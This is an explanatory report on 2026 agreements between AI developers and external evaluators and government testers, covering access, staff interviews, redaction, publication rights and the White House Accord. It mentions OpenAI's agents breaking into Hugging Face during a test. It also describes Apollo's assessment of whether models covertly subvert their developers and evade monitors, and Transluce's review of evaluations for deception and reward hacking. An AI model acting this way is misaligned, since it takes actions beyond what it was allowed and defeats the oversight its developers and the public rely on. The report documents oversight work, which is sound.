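# Negotiated and fixed safety conditions in agreements between AI developers and external overseers

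## What safety conditions are and who agrees them

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, that train advanced general-purpose models and decide when to release them. They do much of the safety testing themselves, but they also let outsiders examine the models and, in a few cases, how the company trains and safeguards them. Agreements set out what the outsiders may examine, how long they have and what they may tell the public afterwards. A developer and an outsider negotiate some of these terms between themselves, while a legislature or standards body writes others in advance for all developers. People disagree about how much to leave to negotiation.

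### Developers, overseers and conditions

An external overseer is a body outside the developer that examines its models or practices. Many are private evaluators, meaning nonprofits or consultancies with no official standing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a prominent nonprofit evaluator, and SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide.

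Governments have also set up institutes to test models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. These institutes have public money and official standing, but they normally get access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. An authority with legal powers can require developers to cooperate. The EU's AI Act, for instance, obliges developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues note in *From Principles to Rules* (2024).

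In practice, private evaluators and public authorities differ most in what they are left with if they and the developer reach no agreement, which largely determines how much each side can demand. A private evaluator that rejects a developer's terms gets no access to the unreleased model, and the developer can usually release it anyway or ask someone else. An authority that rejects the terms still has the powers its statute gives it.

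A safety condition is a term that requires a developer to do, allow or disclose something for the sake of safety, such as letting an evaluator test a model before release or reporting an incident. A clause that binds only the evaluator, such as a duty to protect trade secrets, is not a safety condition, although it can determine how effective the safety conditions in the same agreement are.

### What an agreement settles

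Scope determines which questions the overseer may pursue. When METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, it examined whether the model could accelerate AI research and development. Its summary explicitly excluded the model's alignment (whether its behaviour follows the intended goals and limits), according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The summary was therefore not a general certificate of safety.

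Access is what the overseer may see and use. It ranges from the public interface that every customer has to internal systems. Where a developer or a standard divides this range into defined grades, each grade is an access level. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems. Evaluators ask to talk to staff separately from asking to read files. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that in October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews.

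The time allowed for testing limits how much of its access an overseer can use. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days for testing OpenAI's model Astra before release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more, according to NPR. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately got four days.

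Publication terms set who decides what is published and when. A developer may insist on approving the text, or it may let the evaluator publish without asking. Many arrangements fall between these. For the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final wording. A redaction right is a developer's contractual right to remove confidential material from an overseer's report. On paper, this is much narrower than a veto, but how much narrower depends on how the contract defines "confidential" and whether the overseer may tell readers that something is missing. An attestation is a developer's formal confirmation of a fact, which an evaluator may then publish. It is useful when the evaluator could not inspect the underlying record, but readers must then rely on the developer's word.

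Agreements also cover payment and conflicts of interest. METR did the Opus 5.5 work unpaid, whereas Anthropic will fund the work of the consulting firm Accenture directly, Tom's Guide reports. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

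The remaining term is the remedy for breach, which sets out what happens if the developer does less than it agreed to. Public accounts of these agreements rarely mention one. When OpenAI gave SecureBio four days instead of five, SecureBio recorded the shortfall in its disclosure, and NPR reports no other consequence. A contract could go further, for example by extending the test period or delaying the release.

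Most of the contracts are unpublished. Outsiders know a few terms from published contract text, more from one party's summary, and others only from press reports, and these sources deserve different degrees of trust. A developer's summary of its own contract is probably accurate about the terms it covers, but the developer chose which terms to cover.

### Who sets a term and how specific it is

Whether a safety condition is negotiated or set by law does not determine how strict or specific its wording is.

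A negotiated condition is a safety condition that one developer and one overseer agree on between themselves. A fixed condition is one that a rule-maker has set in advance, in the same words, for every developer in a class. A rule-maker can combine the two by setting a fixed minimum, which is a set of fixed conditions that no agreement may go below, and leaving other terms to negotiation.

Schuett and colleagues describe a spectrum of specificity, with rules at one end and principles at the other. In their driving example, a motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. Policymakers settle the content of a rule when they draft it, but the company subject to a principle settles its content later, by interpreting the words and acting on them. Schuett and colleagues place individual requirements on the spectrum, rather than whole regimes,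 because a regime usually mixes rules and principles.

They then ask separately who should set the requirements. Their candidates are legislators, regulators and standards bodies, all of which write rules for a whole class of companies. Their scheme leaves out contracts written by a developer and an evaluator, but how specific the conditions are and who sets them are separate questions there too. Specificity can change while the rule-maker stays the same. In US nuclear regulation, one of their examples, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved from specific requirements for power plants towards principles from the 1990s onwards.

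An evaluator's access to a model before release can serve as the example. The wordings below are illustrations, not quotations from real agreements.

| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| **Negotiated** | The developer will give this evaluator the final model for ten business days before release. | The developer will give this evaluator reasonable access before release. |
| **Fixed** | Every developer must give an independent evaluator the final model for at least 20 business days before release. | Every developer must give an independent evaluator adequate access before release. |

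In practice, terms vary in how precise they are. OpenAI's five days for SecureBio were negotiated and precise. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is vague about what staff may share and more precise about what they may not. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, but not customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

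Numbers meant for a whole class can also be less strict than they look. AEF-1 gives 20 days as the time an evaluation "often" needs, and it is evaluators who adopt the standard. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the US government access to models for up to thirty days before release. Thirty days is the maximum, so two days of access would be within the limit.

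When a condition uses a vague term such as "adequate", someone has to decide what it means, and under a principle the company decides first. A fixed but vague condition can therefore leave a developer freer than a contract that specifies a number of days, at least until a regulator objects. Six companies can also sign the same term without any of them being legally bound by it. Schuett and colleagues expressly set aside the question of whether a term is binding.

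### Flexibility, transparency and auditability

Flexibility is one of three tests for comparing ways of setting terms. It measures how easily a condition can change when models, risks or testing methods change. Schuett and colleagues think legislation usually takes the longest to update. Standards can also be slow to change when many parties have to agree. Two parties to a contract can amend it in an afternoon if both want to. A contract that is easy to reopen gives the evaluator a chance to ask for a new kind of access, but it also gives the developer a chance to withdraw an old one.

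Transparency is how much people outside the agreement can learn about its terms and the overseer's findings. A developer may publish a summary of the contract while the evaluator's report stays confidential. In other cases, a release document gives the evaluators' results but little about how they reached them. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, recommended that auditors disclose their methodological choices and their criteria for independence.

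Auditability is whether someone other than the developer and the overseer can check that the developer met a condition. An auditor needs criteria to check against, and the NTIA thinks these should be substantive and apply whatever the developer has claimed about its system. Anyone with the correspondence could check whether SecureBio had five business days, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether it had reasonable access.

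A condition can pass one of these tests and fail another. A developer might publish a promise of "sufficient access" that nobody can verify. The public would learn nothing from a confidential contract that includes dates, but an auditor bound to secrecy could check each of its terms.

### From the first testing agreements to the White House Accord

The US government reached its first testing agreements with AI developers in August 2024, under President Biden. The Trump administration renegotiated them, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for access to new models before release. CGTN (2026) called this a policy shift because the administration had until then avoided regulating AI. Private evaluators mostly worked at short notice. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that they often hear about a model only 10 to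 14 days before its public release.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more lasting arrangement. He wanted every leading developer to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, who would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that July, which Amodei took as a warning to the whole industry. He cited banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other companies. Because laws take time, he also urged companies to set voluntary standards in parallel (quoted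 in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that such evaluators were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. NPR described him only as interested in such a setup. "Employee-like" is closer to a principle than to a rule, because access varies between teams within a company and somebody has to specify which employees are meant. Anthropic did so in October, when it took in a METR team with access roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams.

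On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, although his company had agreed to government testing in May. The signatories agreed to monitor their models through internal controls and to have an internal team check that the controls work. They also agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, and to have an independent board committee receive the reports. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

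The Accord specifies very little about how the outside review should work. It does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, and it leaves standards to regular meetings of the companies, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It requires an independent reviewer to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. It leaves access, time, publication, payment and remedy open, so a developer could apparently satisfy the clause by hiring a firm for a week and showing the report only to its board.

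In November, Amodei compared the Accord's steps to his own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that it had "advocated similar steps across the industry." This overstates the similarity, since the Accord's clause on outside review includes neither embedding nor employee-like access. In the same essay, he proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal legislation, which would turn Anthropic's voluntary promise into a fixed condition. The Accord's signatories had already raised the possibility of legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

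## The 2026 contracts between AI companies and independent evaluators

The White House Accord left the terms of outside review to the companies and the evaluators they chose. The two sides worked out many of these terms over the next seven weeks, first at Anthropic, which announced its arrangements on 15 October 2026, and then at OpenAI, which announced its own on 16 November. Reuters saw one of the unpublished contracts and reported one clause from it. Accounts of the talks come largely from people who spoke to Reuters anonymously.

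### The Hugging Face inquiry

Investigators in August had already run into many of the problems that the negotiators faced in October. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate the agents' behavior. Their work at OpenAI was planned to last two days. Reuters reported that the investigators spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

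OpenAI invited the team back both times, according to Mother Jones. The terms therefore changed in the evaluators' favour. Under a contract fixed at two days, they would have been left with the incomplete transcripts. But as far as outsiders know, OpenAI could also have declined to invite them back after the first visit. On 28 July METR had published a non-binding outline of the questions such an inquiry should answer, the access it might require and how investigators should share the findings.

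Six days was still a short time for three people to analyse so much material. They acknowledged in their report that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated well below those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong or overconfident. These admissions are the researchers' own, though Mother Jones, which collected them, is hostile to the whole arrangement, and its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

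OpenAI then redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI ultimately gave them. They also disclosed that they had worried a developer might hesitate to bring in outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this worry had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. No contract would reveal this influence, and it did not require OpenAI to have a veto. Nothing suggests that the researchers suppressed a finding, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

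### Who controls the text

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish.

The companies feared that embedded staff would carry proprietary information to rivals. One of the two people described measures under discussion to prevent this. Company employees might observe the embedded teams at work, and evaluators might have to stay away from other developers while embedded at one.

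A tighter definition of "confidential" would not have removed the disagreement, because the information an evaluator needs to judge a risk can be what a company regards as crucial intellectual property. For example, if a company's training method turned out to reward a model for concealing its mistakes, the method would be both a trade secret and the most important finding in the report. A person with experience of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

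By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person cited by Reuters. Reuters gave no reason for the change and reported no similar progress at OpenAI.

Both companies replied to Reuters, and neither reply quite contradicts the story. Anthropic said that seeking significant control did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, so the description may still fit some of them. It said it had made clear in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could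 disclose whether it had made major redactions. The story came out in the week of 12 October, so Anthropic, at least, was describing its position after the change.

Reuters saw one of the contracts already in use for model evaluations. The contract can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely put such clauses in contracts with outside firms.

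### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic said that it was developing three levels of access for evaluators. Evaluators at the first level conduct narrowly scoped investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions, which they may challenge publicly. The third level adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those at the second.

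METR is in the third tier. Anthropic gives METR's team of six hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, privileged material or model architecture (the design of the neural network). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

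The right to question a redaction is weaker than a right to refuse one, since the text stays hidden even if METR objects. But it gives Anthropic a reason to avoid bad redactions. If METR announced that Anthropic had removed the main evidence for a finding, readers would know that the evidence existed and roughly what it concerned, and journalists would ask about it. How well this works depends on how willing METR is to embarrass a company whose offices it works in.

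SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review. In September, Anthropic announced a partnership in which Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would be the first embedded evaluator. The work would include model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. The two companies had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. By mid-October, Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It was also in talks with Hugging Face.

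Anthropic says it uses tiers because trust takes time, and METR's case fits that explanation. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk since October 2025, and in March 2026 it published the results of a three-week test of some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems. SecureBio's case fits less well, because it still needs approval to publish even though it had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report. A cautious company might want more than one pilot before giving up control over reports on biological weapons, where a careless detail could be dangerous. But under this scheme, a first-tier evaluator has to earn promotion from Anthropic by producing reviews that Anthropic approves.

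METR has published two further reviews of the August risk report since the announcement. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the 5 November review, on the risks of automating AI research, alarmed people in the field about how close the leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful models autonomously, and some called for new regulation. A developer that controlled the text would have had a motive to soften such a review, so its publication is some evidence that METR can publish freely in practice, although outsiders don't know whether Anthropic ever wanted to block anything in it.

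### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for what its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls a pilot. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, dated its own announcement 13 November, so at least its agreement was in place before the joint announcement three days later.

Apollo, which studies whether models deceive or undermine their developers, will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model is rewarded for good results), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Transluce will review the quality and coverage of the evaluations that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (obtaining the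 reward without doing the task as intended).

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Its researchers will monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this work is primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The Substack newsletter thezvi concluded that this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which seems right. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but it is an odd choice to judge the result of a training run it helped debug, because it is partly responsible for that result.

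### OpenAI's protocols, clause by clause

OpenAI published a set of protocols, under six headings, for all four engagements. Transluce's summary of its own agreement is the most detailed account of how the protocols work in practice.

Under the protocols, each engagement begins with scoping and iteration, and OpenAI then provides the access and resources for the agreed scope. Each assessor gets a selection of materials, which may include model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and to their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Transluce will also see selected evaluations, many transcripts from past training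 and evaluation runs, and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. It can request more during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run that OpenAI selected. ITPro reported that METR would carry out two assessments. OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, says the second, a broader test of monitoring, is only preliminarily agreed and depends on the two sides settling its scope.

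The second heading is a secure on-site environment. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI on devices that OpenAI supplies. OpenAI must approve each staff member beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. OpenAI understandably wants to vet people to protect its secrets, but "conflict of interest" is broad enough to exclude a critic, and Transluce's summary mentions no appeal specifically for a rejected staff member. The summary also does not list observation by OpenAI employees among the conditions, although the companies had discussed it in October.

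If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then escalate to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, which lets it bypass a manager who wants to suppress a result. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings regardless of what is published. The process includes no outside arbitrator, so the final decision remains with OpenAI or its foundation.

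The heading on employee discussions and attestation covers how assessors may use what staff tell them. OpenAI approves in advance which employees an assessor may talk to. The company told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to others and can use an established process to obtain attestations from OpenAI about what they learn informally.

Another heading covers conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period normally restricts where someone may work after leaving a sensitive role, which would address the companies' fear about rivals. Transluce lists no such period among its terms. Whatever the rule is, it does not stop one organisation from working with two developers, since METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it may still restrict individuals.

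The last heading, on publication, also covers responsible disclosure periods, a term from computer security for the time a company gets to fix a flaw before the person who found it makes it public. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives the text before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other nonpublic information. Reuters used a stronger word, "require", for Anthropic's right. The difference may be small in practice, since a disagreement about redactions goes up the same chain to OpenAI's executives and the foundation's committee.

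A second restriction, probably the more serious one, bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Access to unreleased models is a large part of what distinguishes embedded work from ordinary testing. The public will see no results for at least one of the models in the pilot unless OpenAI releases that model.

### Apollo's agreement as a worked case

Apollo had publicly argued for more than it got. On 29 September it published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The paper added that some of the worst risks may also arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and called for evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo's *Principles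 for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, proposed organising the work around a developer's safety claims, which the evaluators would try to verify or refute.

The agreement with OpenAI adopts this structure. A team of six will work inside the company for four months and assess four claims, as quoted by thezvi:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
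- Strong evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will give the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

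For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, records of interventions in training, and behaviour that its monitors have flagged. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Apollo will be able to query intermediate checkpoints and see the rewards and available reasoning traces from reinforcement learning runs. This is far more access than a customer or an ordinary pre-release tester would get, but it covers only the agreed claims and specific models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

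That last promise is hard to check, because an unfavourable training record is likely to contain intellectual property as well, and Apollo would see only the stated reason.

OpenAI selects which of its employees are approved contacts for Apollo, though Apollo can suggest people. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before it can have a substantive conversation with them, according to NPR. For example, an engineer who knew that a monitor had been switched off for a week could tell Apollo if she were an approved contact. If she were not, she might well decide to say nothing once she learned that OpenAI had to be brought in.

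If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo something, Apollo can publish it only if it can establish the fact independently, for example from monitoring records, or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. There is a fair reason for this rule, because an engineer may be mistaken, and a company should be able to correct an error before it appears in a public report. But the rule also means that a true and embarrassing fact with no supporting records reaches readers only with OpenAI's cooperation. Apollo's right to report a refusal is the main protection against abuse, but it protects only against refusals and doesn't help when an engineer never speaks to Apollo.

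Under the redaction terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo secured a broad right to describe those limits, but not the employee-equivalent access it had called for seven weeks earlier.

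### The terms side by side

Seven arrangements can be compared term by term. "Not stated" marks the many gaps in the public accounts of them.

| Evaluator | Access | Staff interviews | Publication | Redaction | Payment | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, privileged material or architecture | Staff may share much as they would with a colleague | No veto by Anthropic | Narrowly defined; METR may question it publicly | None | Not stated |
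| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | Narrow; reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Not stated | Needs Anthropic's approval | Not stated separately | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Faculty at Anthropic** | More limited than METR's; details not stated | Not stated | More limited than METR's; details not stated | Not stated | Anthropic pays | Not stated |
| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records for four claims | Staff selected by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest names | Two reports; staff remarks need attestation or independent proof | Confidential material, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect | Not stated | Four months |
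| **Transluce at OpenAI** | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | Researchers approved by OpenAI | One report; nothing on internal-only models | Nonpublic information; Transluce may disclose a meaningful effect | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Six weeks |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Checkpoints, run records and monitoring records from one training run | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated |
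| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not stated | Some findings as work proceeds | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The entries for METR's payment are based on its general statement that it accepts no compensation for this kind of work, although companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models).

Evaluators were most open about redactions, where they had won something they could show readers. No evaluator's row lists a financial penalty or extra time if the developer fails to meet its obligations. Apollo and Transluce can complain publicly, and Transluce can also complain to the foundation's committee.

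METR reached two very different agreements within about a month, with the same staff to draw on and the same public demands. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it broad access to internal systems and allows it to report on the company's practices. Its agreement with OpenAI covers only one training run, though it could go deeper in places because it includes checkpoints and detailed records from that run. The difference in breadth is hard to explain by anything about METR, and much easier to explain by what each developer was willing to give.

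### METR's October proposals

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, publish assessments on time and disclose redactions and limits on access, Reuters reported. METR also wrote a proposal that month for assessing the alignment of unreleased models. In a passage quoted by Mother Jones, it argued that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. This would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

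The contracts come closest to these proposals in letting evaluators be open about limits on their work. METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions, Apollo can report a refused attestation, and Transluce will publish its rejected requests. Such terms put little burden on a developer that behaves reasonably, which may be why both companies accepted them.

OpenAI's terms are the furthest from the proposal for private interviews. The company either selects the employee beforehand or has to join the conversation when someone else comes forward, so the interviews are hardly private. Anthropic comes closer by letting staff share information with METR much as they would with a colleague, but this does not by itself guarantee that they can talk to METR without management finding out.

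There is less to compare on timeliness. Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December, while Apollo's four-month pilot has no announced start date. Neither organization has given a publication date. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval, and the description of the first tier gives no deadline for Anthropic to decide.

Anthropic's agreement gives METR much of the access described in the proposal, but not access to model architecture. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's scope was "less expansive" than in METR's alignment proposal, which outlined a broad survey of misalignment. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, using Hugging Face as its example.

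### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI's descriptions of the assessments are consistent with this. OpenAI offers Apollo and Transluce conversations with researchers "who can provide context", but mentions no such conversations in METR's first assessment. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an outsider is missing.

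She also objected that no assessor can read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Safety documents and evaluation results contain only what someone chose to include, while messages would show an assessor which problems worried the staff before anyone wrote a report. The messages would also expose a great deal of private and commercially sensitive conversation, so a developer might reasonably want to limit searches of them. OpenAI's pilot excludes the messages entirely instead of allowing limited searches.

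thezvi made a broader criticism. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although Amodei had put that task at the centre of his proposal for embedded evaluators. The newsletter nevertheless welcomed the pilot as a set of valuable investigations by credible partners that nobody had forced on OpenAI. It also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Measured against the Accord's loose wording, the programme probably passes.

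Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that while at the company he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and scope. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Nobody, he wrote, had a good answer. Balesni had reason to be angry with OpenAI, but Transluce, which did not, wrote in its announcement that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level access.

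Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and share what it learns so that best practices can develop. For example, OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information about how evaluation results affect release decisions, although they have not finalised the details.

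OpenAI is right that the industry had not agreed on a standard, but Apollo and METR had published drafts, a large group of evaluators had listed minimum conditions in an open letter, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it works under. The lack of a standard explains why each evaluator had to negotiate its own terms, but not why OpenAI's terms fell so far below Altman's promise. Anthropic had no standard to follow either when it gave METR employee-like access a month earlier.

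## Agreements between AI companies and public authorities

OpenAI could offer its evaluators much less than Altman had promised because their only alternative was to walk away. The US government's testing agreements are voluntary, so a developer can decline them much as it can turn down METR. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more leverage in 2025, because OpenAI needed them not to oppose its corporate restructuring and they could have gone to court over it. They obtained twenty written commitments in return for letting it proceed.

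### Testing agreements with the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency that does not regulate companies. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST said it had renegotiated the existing partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not specify which terms had changed.

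The agreements cover evaluations before and after release, and joint research. They allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. The release version refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or the safeguards are hiding it.

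"Frequently" describes how often developers supply such versions, which the agreements may or may not require. NIST quoted no clause from the agreements, so its announcement doesn't establish how long CAISI gets with a model, whether the developer must wait for the results, or who may publish them. NIST credited the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the developer decides what to do about a dangerous finding.

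By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST gave this figure on the day it announced the three new agreements, so it covers work done before them. It shows that developers hand over models even when nobody can force them to. But NIST did not break the total down by company or report how often a finding had changed a model or delayed its release.

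### The June 2026 order on "covered frontier models"

The executive order of June 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models" and allows up to thirty days of government access to them before release. The fullest description comes from a newsletter, The Default State's *Washington Wants Frontier AI Standards Without Frontier AI Laws*, which is a weaker source than the order itself. The National Security Agency, the Treasury and other agencies are to maintain a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can offer the government secure access and work with it to choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early too.

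The order sets the same threshold for every developer, but participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or permits. Because the benchmark is classified, the public can't check whether a particular model should have qualified.

In early July the Financial Times reported that the government was in advanced talks with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others about voluntary release standards. According to The Default State, the talks covered capability benchmarks, the review timeline, and who could access the models in the United States and abroad. The newsletter suggested that the thirty-day window might become the default or vary with a model's risks. The White House Accord left that question open in September.

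The Default State also argued that large American developers cannot treat such a scheme as truly optional, because ignoring a national security request could damage their reputation and lead to legislation. That is plausible for companies that want government contracts or fear new laws. But this pressure is not a legal duty, and it depends on how much the administration in office cares about testing.

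### The block on the UK institute

The US government has also stopped testing that it was not involved in. It blocked the UK's AI Security Institute from getting early access to new models until October 2026. Like CAISI, the institute depends on developers' consent, but that consent was not enough to secure access during the block.

A better contract between the institute and a developer, even one that named the model, the dates and the staff, would have been useless while the block lasted because it would not have bound the US government. Private evaluators based abroad could face the same difficulty if the US government decided that their access was a security risk.

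### What California and Delaware had to bargain with

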